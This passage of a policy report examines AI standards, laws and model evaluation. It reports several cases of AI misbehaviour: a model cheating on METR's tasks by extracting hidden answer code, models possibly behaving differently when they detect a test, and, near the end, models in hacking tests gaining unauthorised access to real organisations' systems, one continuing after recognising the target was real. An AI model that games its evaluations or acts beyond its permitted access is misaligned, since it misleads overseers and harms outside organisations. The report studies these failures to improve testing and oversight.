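The law also requires developers to follow their frameworks. If a developer writes that it will assess every model according to a particular standard and then fails to do so, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law can therefore turn a voluntary reference to a standard into an enforceable promise, which also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise companies to promise as little as possible.

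A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. As under the EU's Code, outsiders get an explanation but have no say in the decision.

Standards may also affect which companies the law covers. By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", considering widely accepted national and international standards. The legislature would then decide whether to act on it.

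### What would an American auditor measure against?

SB 53 does not require an outside audit, but other American measures and proposals provide for auditors. They differ on what the auditors would check a company against.

| Measure | Main content | What an auditor would measure against |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers publish and follow a framework | The developer's own framework |
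| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties from January 2027 | The developer's own framework |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual outside audits from 2028 | Probably the developer's own framework |
| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | State-approved private bodies certify models | The private body's approved rules |
| California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025 | Registration and conduct rules for AI auditors | Whatever another law or a contract specifies |
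| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | The company's internal controls |

New York closely aligned its RAISE Act with California's law before finalizing it. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). If a developer already has a framework for California, an auditor could use much of the same document in both states.

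Illinois goes further by providing for annual outside audits. No formal standard for frontier models exists yet, so auditors will probably begin by checking whether a developer followed its own framework. Such an audit could reveal a skipped test or a missing report, but it could not show whether the framework was strict enough. A company with an easy framework might pass more easily than one with an ambitious framework.

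SB 813 is the bill closest to the European approach. Its original text would have let California's attorney general approve private organisations to write rules for AI developers and certify their models. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm from their models. This resembles the presumption of conformity, because the state would attach a legal benefit to rules that it had approved but not written. Unlike JTC 21, however, these organisations could compete to certify the same developers, which might reward the most lenient one.

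AB 1405 would require auditors to register with the state and avoid certain conflicts of interest, making it harder for companies to hire a friendly auditor. But even an independent auditor needs criteria to audit against, and the bill leaves those for others to write.

Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it included terms on internal controls and an external auditor. If one of a company's controls required the chief executive to approve every release, the auditor could confirm that each release had a signature even if the chief executive had seen no test results. A shared standard could specify what evidence the chief executive must review, but the accord is voluntary, so a company could still withdraw.

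### China's overlapping institutions

In China, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024 that covers catastrophic risks as well as bias and data leaks. These risks include AI helping with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possible loss of control over future AI. Companies do not have to follow this guidance.

The Chinese government can also make standards compulsory. Since September 2025, a mandatory national standard has specified how to label AI-generated content. A mandatory standard for dangerous capabilities would tie standards to law more directly than the EU does, because companies could not choose another way to comply.

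Chinese standards experts and safety researchers also meet in programmes that no law requires. One example is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 report for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led the group that produced it. The group included staff from CAICT, the state research institute that also works on AI standards, among them Hu Naying, who had represented CAICT at the London summit. It also included people from the British Standards Institution, SaferAI and developers such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent.

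The list includes people who only commented on the report, so it shows that these institutions have a working connection but not how much each influenced the text. The recommendations combine the two approaches. The report recommends testing before deployment and setting capability thresholds in advance for dangers that could be widespread and hard to reverse, and routine oversight and periodic review for less urgent risks.

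Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group also assessed how well 24 countries were prepared to govern frontier AI. Most did better on institutions than on technical evaluation or checking compliance. A country can therefore have a law and an agency before it has reliable methods for judging a model.

### Does law make the two communities cooperate?

Safety researchers and standards writers began working together before any law required them to, though the prospect of legislation influenced this work. In 2019, two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, Cihon urged safety researchers to join standards committees. No law required the London summit or the Oxford memo. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted good standards to be ready when lawmakers needed them.

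Law has had a clearer effect on documents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer's framework might look like. It draws mainly on the EU's Code, but also on SB 53 and METR's study of company policies. The Future of Life Institute (2025) used the Code's measures to compare eight developers, including Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which have not signed it. A company that wants one framework for several jurisdictions now has good reason to combine capability thresholds with risk management steps.

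The AI Act has had a mixed effect on cooperation between standards writers and safety researchers. It gave standards writers the job of drafting standards for high-risk systems, and it gave the Code of Practice for general-purpose models to a group in which safety researchers were prominent. Both groups gained influence, but neither needed the other's approval to finish its work. The AI Office connects them, since its staff observe JTC 21's meetings and enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

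Hennessy and Mügge distinguish between organisations that depend on the EU for their authority and those that do not. The EU formally authorises CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards, and can withdraw that authority. It has to use persuasion, funding or public support to influence organisations that do not depend on it, and most safety researchers belong to such organisations. A law cannot make these researchers spend years on unpaid drafting, though it can make their expertise more valuable to a committee.

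A Commission request for standards on general-purpose models would be the best test of whether law drives cooperation between safety researchers and standards writers. The committee that received it would need people who can evaluate frontier models, and safety researchers would know that the resulting standard could replace the Code as the easiest way to comply. If many of them joined, that would be strong evidence that law drives cooperation. If the committee instead copied the Code with little help from them, the law would have aligned the standard with the Code without getting the two groups to work together.

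## What would turn a model evaluation into a standard test?

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to show that their model evaluations are valid and reproducible, but it does not prescribe the tests. A committee writing standards for general-purpose models would have to supply much of the missing detail. At present, two careful evaluators can test the same model and get results so different that only one set would warrant strict safeguards.

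A standard test would specify enough of the procedure for different laboratories to run it on different models and compare the results. Safety researchers and standards writers each have part of the knowledge needed to design one.

Safety researchers know how to draw out abilities that a model does not show by default, a practice they call capability elicitation. They reword the instructions, give the model more time to reason or supply better tools. NAAIMES, the new name of the international network of AI safety institutes, warns in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators who skip this work can badly underestimate a model. Evaluators can also overdo it by adjusting the instructions until they suit the particular tasks in the test. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests using a few tasks to explore, 70–80% of the tasks to improve the set-up, and the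 remaining 20–30% only for the final result.

Standards and measurement experts know how to find out why a test result varies. A language model can give different answers to the same question even on its least random setting, and the same model may perform differently when different companies host it. If two laboratories follow the same written protocol and get different scores, the protocol has probably left something out.

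Others need to be able to repeat a standard test, or its results are of little use for comparison. The test also needs good elicitation, because poor instructions will make it underestimate what the model can do every time it is run.

### Six things to fix

A standard test has to settle at least six matters. For a test of hacking ability, the rules might look like this invented example.

| What the standard fixes | Possible rule |
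|---|---|
| Quantity measured | The share of simulated company networks that a model can break into without human help |
| Task set | 200 private networks, each checked by three security specialists |
| Tools | A command line, common hacking programs, no internet access and a fixed budget for each attempt |
| Scoring | The average success rate over five attempts at each network, with a repeat of any attempt that exploits a fault in the test itself |
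| Uncertainty | A 95% confidence interval beside every score |
| Retirement | A new version when tasks leak or several models score above 90% |

The scoring rule can change a result greatly. Suppose a model breaks into each network on 20% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. If evaluators report the average success rate, the expected score is 20%. If they count a network as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, it rises to 67%. If they require at least three successes out of five, it falls to 6%. The 67% figure is most relevant to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, while the 6% figure is more useful to a security firm that needs a dependable tool.

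The statement of uncertainty shows whether the test was large enough to support a decision. A model that succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts scores 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%. If a company's threshold were 40%, the model could be on either side of it. With 60 successes in 200 attempts, the interval narrows to about 24–37%, so the model is probably below the threshold.

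NIST has worked on better ways to calculate such intervals. It analysed results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks using generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical models that can separate differences between tasks from other sources of variation. In many cases this measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task it could complete half the time. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

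The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

If a law required extra safeguards at 50 hours, the model would need them under the second and third methods but not under the first.

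A standard test would need an agreed way to score cheating, which is still missing. METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, but this can underestimate a model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success can overestimate ability, because reading a hidden answer takes less engineering skill than working it out. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is over five years of full-time work.

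How to treat an exploit also depends on what the test measures. An exploit avoids the task in a test of ordinary programming, but in a test of hacking, finding an unexpected fault in the environment could be strong evidence of the ability that worries people.

Even with a shared scoring rule, evaluators who looked for cheating in different ways could report different scores, because any cheating they missed would count as success. The standard would therefore have to specify how to search the records of each attempt. NAAIMES recommends reading a sample by hand and using language models to scan the rest, after checking the scanners against human judgements. It also asks evaluators who find a loophole to record it and consider rerunning the affected tasks.

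If a model exploits a loophole in a task, the best rule would usually be to close the loophole and repeat the task, since this replaces a doubtful result with a new measurement. Long tasks take more resources to repeat, and the model may find another loophole, so evaluators would still need a fallback. They should choose it before they see the scores.

METR did not consider any of its three figures robust. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. A standard scoring rule would have produced a single figure without making the test suitable for this model.

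### Two scores on the same games

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar puzzle games by playing them. The model plays through a harness, which is software that shows it each game, passes on its moves and controls what information it keeps between moves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations instead of losing the early parts.

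| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

This case lacks a rule for the tools and settings given to the model. The two usually quoted figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 percentage points. A standard would have to set the effort level or require it to be reported too, because it made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the other.

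OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI argued that evaluators should use the settings its customers use.

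The company had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the company's claim that the harness makes a large difference. ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, because a common interface lets people compare developers. It now plans to publish both results, clearly labeled.

Without those labels, readers can draw the wrong conclusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was still far ahead, but the comparison exaggerated its lead.

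NAAIMES offers a way to decide how much of an evaluation to standardise. Evaluators should always score answers the same way, but whether they should give every model the same instructions and settings depends on what they want to find out. To learn what a model can do at its best, they may need to adapt the set-up to that model.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are usually meant to measure the most a model can do, so a company should not rely on a basic harness to conclude that its model is safe. But a high score on a hacking test may delay a release, so the company has less incentive to seek one than it does on a puzzle benchmark such as ARC-AGI-3, where a high score is good publicity. A standard could therefore require a common minimum of tools and effort and let outside evaluators add anything that raises the score.

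### Faulty tasks in a popular benchmark

Fixing the tools and the scoring does not help if the tasks are wrong. SWE-bench Pro gives models changes to make in real software projects and runs hidden tests on the results. Its public set has 731 tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for that older benchmark, whose tasks had increasingly appeared in training data.

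In July, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. After AI agents had examined each one several times, a researcher judged 200 to be broken. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each suspicious task and identified 249 as broken.

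OpenAI found four main faults:

- The hidden tests demanded details that the instructions did not mention, so correct solutions failed.
- The instructions left out requirements that nobody could reasonably have guessed.
- The hidden tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions passed.
- The instructions pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour.

Some of these faults raise the score and others lower it, so evaluators cannot correct it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task would have earned only 70%, so at least 10 points of the top score must have come from broken tasks, perhaps because their tests were too easy or because the model had seen the solutions.

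The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had also chosen the benchmark for a public dashboard meant to inform safety discussions, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark. Some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

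The benchmark lacked rules for checking its tasks before people relied on them and for retiring it when people found faults. OpenAI's audit helped, but a company that sells models should not be the main judge of which tests stay in use. A standard could require specialists from outside the AI companies to attempt a sample of the tasks, look for correct solutions that fail and wrong ones that pass, and publish the error rate. It would also have to name someone with the authority to withdraw the test.

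### What standards committees are writing

SC 42's main work on testing is the ISO/IEC 42119 series. Four of its parts bear most directly on these problems:

- **Part 2, an overview of testing.** ISO (2025) published this technical specification in November 2025. It applies an existing series of software testing standards to AI, and helps testers choose methods according to a system's risks.
- **Part 3, verification and validation.** This part covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation. MLCommons reported in late 2025 that it had reached the publication stage.
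- **Part 7, red teaming.** ISO registered the project in April 2025, and it was still an approved work item in August 2026. The planned text covers how to choose objectives and lines of attack, carry out the exercise and report the findings, for all types of AI.
- **Part 8, systems that generate text.** Singapore proposed this part, which deals with both benchmarking and red teaming. By June 2026, ISO reported that a working group had prepared a draft.

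Part 8 comes closest to being a standard for testing language models. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) presents it as a way to make results easier to reproduce and compare. But under the ISO proposal, Part 8 will not set technical quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. It is also limited to systems that take text and produce text, so it may not cover tests in which a model spends hours using software tools, such as METR's tasks and many hacking tests.

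SC 42 has also produced ISO/IEC TR 42106, a technical report that gives an overview of how to benchmark different aspects of an AI system's quality. ISO (2026) published the first edition in July. Technical reports inform readers without setting requirements.

MLCommons has experience running benchmarks, including MLPerf for computing performance and AILuminate for safety. According to MLCommons, parts 2 and 3 of the ISO series cite its benchmarks as examples of standard testing methods, and its members are contributing to part 8. It also works on guidance for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI work, to show companies how to use benchmarks throughout development, not only at the end.

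Being cited as an example gives MLCommons a way to pass on practical lessons, but it does not make the benchmark compulsory or show that it predicts harm. At a panel in February 2026, MLCommons's executive director, Rebecca Weiss, said that benchmarking could help people estimate the uncertainty about how an AI system will behave, according to Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026). Formal committees will need such help if they want evaluators to report more than a single score.

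### Drafts and joint tests from public institutes

NIST is writing several documents on testing, but only its "zero drafts" are meant for submission to standards organisations. NIST prepares these thorough first drafts using public comments, to give a standards committee a text to start from. The committee can then change them through its normal process.

When NIST released a draft on public documentation for models and datasets in July 2026, its zero draft on testing was still an outline. The outline proposes a general framework that organisations could use with ISO and IEC testing standards, and it deliberately avoids specific test methods. Leaving these out makes agreement easier, but a committee that adopted the text would still have to decide how to handle cheating and which harness to use.

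NIST's guidance for evaluators is more detailed. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, first released as a draft in January 2026, covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. A second draft followed in August. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for organisations to design tests for their own purposes. The comment period closed on 6 October. A hospital and a bank could both follow this method and end up with completely different tests. That may suit them, but a regulator could not use the results to rank the models they use.

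The institutes' network, NAAIMES, has gone further than NIST on elicitation. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In July 2026 it published guidance, building on NIST's January draft, to help outside evaluators run existing automated tests. The guidance leaves out red teaming, most questions specific to AI agents, and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. Developers rely on the omitted kinds of test for many of their capability thresholds, so the network has started with the easier part of the problem.

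The institutes also tested models together in November 2024 and February 2025, and ISO's proposal for part 8 cites these exercises as examples of combining several testing methods. Such exercises can reveal instructions that seem clear to their writers but that other laboratories interpret differently. *Safer together*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, argued in 2024 that institutes could recognise each other's evaluations, so that developers would not have to repeat the same test in every country. This would require each institute to trust the others' methods, which a standard protocol would make easier.

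National measurement institutes can also provide a neutral place to run a test. NIST, the US measurement institute, launched a programme in July 2026 in which developers volunteer their models for testing on unseen data. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) says NIST will provide common data, measures and scoring. The first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme does not yet test for dangerous capabilities. A hacking test would need stronger security because the test material could help attackers.

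### Three objections to a fixed test

Once a test is public, developers can train models on its tasks, deliberately or by accident. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the tasks in a benchmark, but the answers to 30% of the tasks leak into its training data and it learns them all. Its expected score rises to 58%, although it is no better at new tasks.

NIST's new programme keeps its tasks secret, which reduces this problem but makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro because it had the public tasks. A test owner could publish a few example tasks, let several independent reviewers see the rest, and release those when the test is retired. The secret tasks could still leak, but outsiders could check afterwards whether the scores had been sound.

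Fixed tests also become too easy. On ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, OpenAI's models went from 0.4% for GPT-5.5 to 62.7% for Astra within months.

A benchmark's owner can replace its tasks while keeping the same method. METR did this in January 2026, when it added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and updated 53 (METR, 2026). The number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. If evaluators run both versions on some of the same models, they can estimate how the old and new scores relate.

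An easy test that no longer helps rank models can still be useful for safety as the first check in an early-warning system like Microsoft's. A model that fails a well-designed test of the basic steps of an attack, even after good elicitation, is unlikely to manage the full attack.

The third objection is that a score is only one part of a risk estimate. A standard test would make that part more reliable, but the score may still mislead analysts if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report signs of this, but warns that a model may detect a test without saying so. Laboratories could then agree closely on a result that does not describe how the model behaves in ordinary use.

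### Standardising the method and leaving the tasks free

Because of these problems, a committee could standardise how people build and report tests without choosing the tasks. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum favoured this approach at the February panel. OpenAI has proposed that outside evaluators disclose the system they tested, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results.

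This approach would have helped in all three examples, but to different degrees. With a rule on reporting the harness, readers could have seen that Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% were not comparable. Mandatory independent checks of the tasks could have exposed many of SWE-bench Pro's faults before other organisations adopted it. METR, however, had already reported all three of its estimates and explained the differences, and even with more disclosure a regulator would not have known which one to use.

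For a model evaluation to become a standard test, the evaluator would need to fix the scoring rule in advance. Researchers in many fields do something similar when they preregister a study, recording their aims and methods before they collect data. NAAIMES describes this as best practice for AI evaluations, with evaluators writing the draft report before they begin work on the model. This would prevent a company from choosing the most convenient treatment of cheating after seeing the results.

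A process standard lets companies choose their own tests, so two companies could comply and still produce results that nobody can compare. That may be acceptable for a customer service chatbot, where the right test depends on the business, but it is less so when a regulator needs to know whether several models have reached the same dangerous level.

The most practical arrangement would be a formal standard for the methods used in all model evaluations, with shared tests only for a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Safety institutes could maintain those tests, keep the tasks private and replace them as models improved. Developers could still run other tests, but would have to report any results that suggested a greater danger than the shared tests did.

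## Who is responsible along the supply chain, and who checks?

A shared test measures a model on its own, but most people use a model inside a product that another company built. When the product fails, the cause may be the model, the software around it or the way people use it. Standards writers have long divided duties between the makers, sellers and users of a product, but they usually start from a stated use and a known maker, both of which a foundation model lacks.

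### Intended use and a known maker

Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, a designer begins with the product's intended use and its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning behaviour that the supplier did not intend but could readily predict. For example, the maker of an infusion pump states that nurses will use it to deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate. The maker can foresee that a tired nurse will enter 50 instead of 5.0, so it adds a warning. Its engineers also know where the pump ends and the hospital's power supply begins, so they know which faults they are responsible for preventing.

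A foundation model's developer cannot neatly define what its product can do. Ziosi and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a frontier system's abilities depend on how people prompt it, which tools they connect and what other software it works with. A model that only answers questions in a chat window may be able to change records or place orders once a customer connects it to the right system. Methods for foreseeing misuse are still immature, and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

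The maker is also hard to identify. ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that each organisation work out its role, such as producing AI, providing it to others or using it. Microsoft and Google both produce and provide AI, and a customer that trains a model further on its own data begins to act as a producer too. Ziosi and her co-authors found little guidance on where to draw the boundary of a system assembled from several companies' parts, and no standard way to list what such a system depends on. One proposal is an "AI bill of materials", a list of a system's components. Without something like it, each company may assume that another has checked how their parts work together.

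Official categories help only a little. Regulators often sort AI systems by sector or level of risk, but a general-purpose model fits several categories at once. A company can also describe its product to attract the lightest rules, for instance by selling software as a note-taking aid while expecting doctors to ask the software for advice.

### A fault in a hospital assistant

In this invented example, a hospital buys an assistant that reads patients' records and drafts the letters they take home. A vendor built it on a developer's language model and added instructions and software that fetches the right records. The hospital sends 2,000 letters a week. About 1 draft in 1,000 leaves out a drug allergy, and doctors checking the drafts catch nine out of ten of these omissions. A letter with a missing allergy therefore goes out about once every five weeks.

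The developer then updates the model. The new version writes better on average but shortens long records more, and 1 draft in 100 now leaves out an allergy. With the same checking, two faulty letters go out every week.

The hospital may not notice, because two mistakes in 2,000 letters look like ordinary human error. The developer may see only that its benchmark scores have improved. The vendor is best placed to spot the change, if its customers report errors. If it serves 40 hospitals of this size, the total will rise from 8 faulty letters a week to 80, starting in the week of the update.

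| | Can see | Can test | Can fix | Must pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it changed the model | The model on general tasks | The model itself, or restore the old version | Notice of updates, known weaknesses and test results |
| Vendor | Its own software and error reports from all its customers | The whole product on a fixed set of records | Its instructions, or add an automatic allergy check | The product's limits to hospitals, and examples of the fault to the developer |
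| Hospital | Patients, finished letters and how staff use the assistant | The product on its own records | Its checking procedure, or switch the assistant off | Errors, near misses and unexpected uses |

The hospital sees the harm first but cannot repair the model, and the developer, who can, may never hear of it. Privacy rules make the fault harder to report, because the clearest example of it is a real patient's record. The vendor would have to reproduce the fault with an invented record before sending it on to the developer.

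Suppose some doctors also start asking the assistant for drug doses. The vendor could have predicted this, since its product has the patient's record open and answers in confident prose. It should therefore either test the assistant on doses or block such questions. The developer can't foresee every vendor's product, but it can tell vendors whether it has tested the model on medical calculations.

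Ziosi and colleagues describe three kinds of information that people need after a model's release: where it is in use, how people use the products built on it, and what harm follows. Researchers often have to piece together where models are in use from surveys and voluntary reports. In the documents that should accompany a model, companies often leave the sections on limitations and evaluation blank, although a hospital would need those most. A widely used template for describing datasets also does not meet the requirements for medical data.

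A contract could fill many of these gaps, but a single hospital has little power to dictate terms to a model developer. A standard could give every buyer the same minimum protections, such as advance notice of updates, the option to keep the old version for a few months and a named contact for faults.

### Who could solve the open problems?

Ziosi and colleagues name people to work on each of their 39 open problems, which fall unevenly into three types.

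| Kind of problem | Number | Example | People named for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scientific consensus | 8 | Giving outside assessors enough access without exposing secrets or helping misuse | Developers' security and evaluation teams, outside evaluators, audit researchers, standards bodies and regulators |
| Conflict with established risk management | 19 | Setting boundaries for models that many products reuse | Regulators, developers along the supply chain, supply-chain experts and standards bodies |
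| Poor implementation | 12 | Getting companies to consider foreseeable misuse | Developers' security teams, security experts from other industries and independent safety researchers |

Developers appear in 37 of the 39 entries and standards bodies in 12. Standards bodies appear in 6 of the 12 entries on poor implementation, but in only 4 of the 19 where two ways of working conflict. This is probably because many of the conflicts need new methods before a committee can write a standard, whereas companies often implement things badly because they lack a shared definition or format.

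Companies and users downstream of the developer appear in only eight entries. That seems too few, since the vendor and the hospital in the example above hold so much of the evidence about real harm. But the counts are only a rough guide. Ziosi and her co-authors warn that a subject may have few listed problems because researchers barely understand it. Some of the labels are also debatable. Outside access is labelled a scientific problem, but developers' commercial interests also limit it.

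### Checking the company or checking the model

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which Anthropic and some other AI companies hold, covers how a company manages its AI work. The hospital could learn from it that a supplier has a procedure for handling reported faults, but not whether this month's model leaves out allergies.

Evidence about a model applies only to one version in one set-up. Management system certificates normally last three years, and an auditor visits at least once a year. A developer that updated its model every two months would release 18 versions in that time. Nobody could repeat a full assessment that often, but the vendor could rerun a small test. With 1,000 old records that contain allergies, it would expect about 1 omission from the old model and 10 from the new one, a large enough difference to justify delaying the update.

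The hospital therefore needs both the certificate, which can cover whether the vendor always runs such a test before an update, and the test result for the update itself.

Checks for catastrophic dangers are harder to arrange because assessors may need to see more than a model's answers. Research cited by Ziosi and colleagues suggests that tests limited to a model's outputs miss some risks. Access to the training data or the model's internal workings could reveal more, but would also create more opportunities for theft. One proposal is to match the level of access to the risk and do the most sensitive work in a secure environment. Assessors also need to keep their test questions from the developer.

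Auditors' independence is a separate problem. In many early audits that companies called "external", the developer chose and paid the auditor, defined the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Requiring audits by law does not by itself make auditors independent. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, rotation among auditors on a regulator's list, and a legal right to publish critical findings. But few organisations have the expertise and computing power to test frontier models, so several developers may rely on the same auditor.

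### What a safety case has to argue

A company can bring its evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind prepares one when a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and industries such as aerospace and car-making now use it too. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller ones and links each to evidence.

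For the hospital assistant, one of the smaller claims might be that software flags any allergy missing from a draft. The evidence would be the software's results on 1,000 old records. The argument would explain why those records resemble the ones the assistant will handle and why doctors will act on the warning. If the old records were all short and the new patients had long histories, the claim could be false even if the results were accurate.

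In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI safety researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but too little of the method. All three work at the University of York, in the tradition of safety engineering. They mainly object that researchers treat the safety case as a justification for releasing a finished model. In established practice, engineers start it when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. They write that an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not merely because the test aircraft did not crash.

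They also object to several details of AI safety cases:

- One published template supports a claim about cyberattacks directly with test results, without an argument that links the two.
- Some researchers would split the case into separate parts, such as one for the first stage of training, which makes it harder to see how decisions at one stage affect another.
- One influential paper suggests turning safety cases into fixed rules, although the method comes from a style of regulation that sets goals and lets each company argue how it meets them.

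They would borrow two things from safety engineering. One is a hazard log, which records each danger and what staff have done about it. The other is a risk owner, who would decide whether to accept the remaining risk using the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle that UK nuclear operators follow. In the hospital example, the vendor's log would list "draft leaves out an allergy" and name its risk owner. A model update would reopen the entry, and the risk owner would have to approve the new version.

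Feakins and colleagues apply this approach to two dangers, models that help with weapons of mass destruction and models that hide their real aims. For weapons, they start with the training data, which is too large for a developer to remove every dangerous fact. The developer then trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests, and adds further safety training because this is imperfect. The risk owner has to accept the remaining risks, including side effects such as a model that flatters its users.

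Their case study only sketches how an argument that a model is safe could look. It draws its evidence from published research rather than one company's records, so it doesn't show that any model is safe. Outside researchers rarely see how a company trains its models, which may partly explain why so much of their work focuses on release.

Some critics doubt the safety case method itself. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and his co-authors reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development, but they acknowledge that a badly run one can become "paper safety", a document used merely to approve what a company already wants to do.

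Ziosi and colleagues point out that engineers designed safety cases for mature technology, and that they become less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. Starting earlier and keeping better records would help a developer manage the hazards it knows about, but would not reveal one that nobody had imagined.

Standards could still make safety cases more useful. Carmakers take many of their safety requirements from the international standard ISO 26262, and Feakins and his co-authors want research towards a similar standard for frontier AI. A standard could require a hazard log, a named risk owner and an update after every major change, and leave the safety argument to the developer.

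### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs led to unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

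Those runs took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

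Other developers had similar incidents with the same tester, Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular confirmed that the breaches disclosed by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were part of one issue. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was "unintentionally made available". Semafor reports that the company stressed that the models had not broken out of a sealed environment, and that it has since cut off their internet access completely.

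Constantin concludes that this was mainly a failure to manage a supplier, not four companies losing control of four models. That fairly describes how the models reached the internet, but their behaviour still affected what happened next. The oldest of Anthropic's three models continued after recognising that it had probably reached a real organisation, while the newest stopped when it realised this. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

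The wider problem was not confined to one supplier. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from an internal test by exploiting an unknown flaw, a different kind of failure from a connection left open by mistake. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Anthropic and OpenAI models also acted against real people and organisations during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

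### Duties between the developer and the tester

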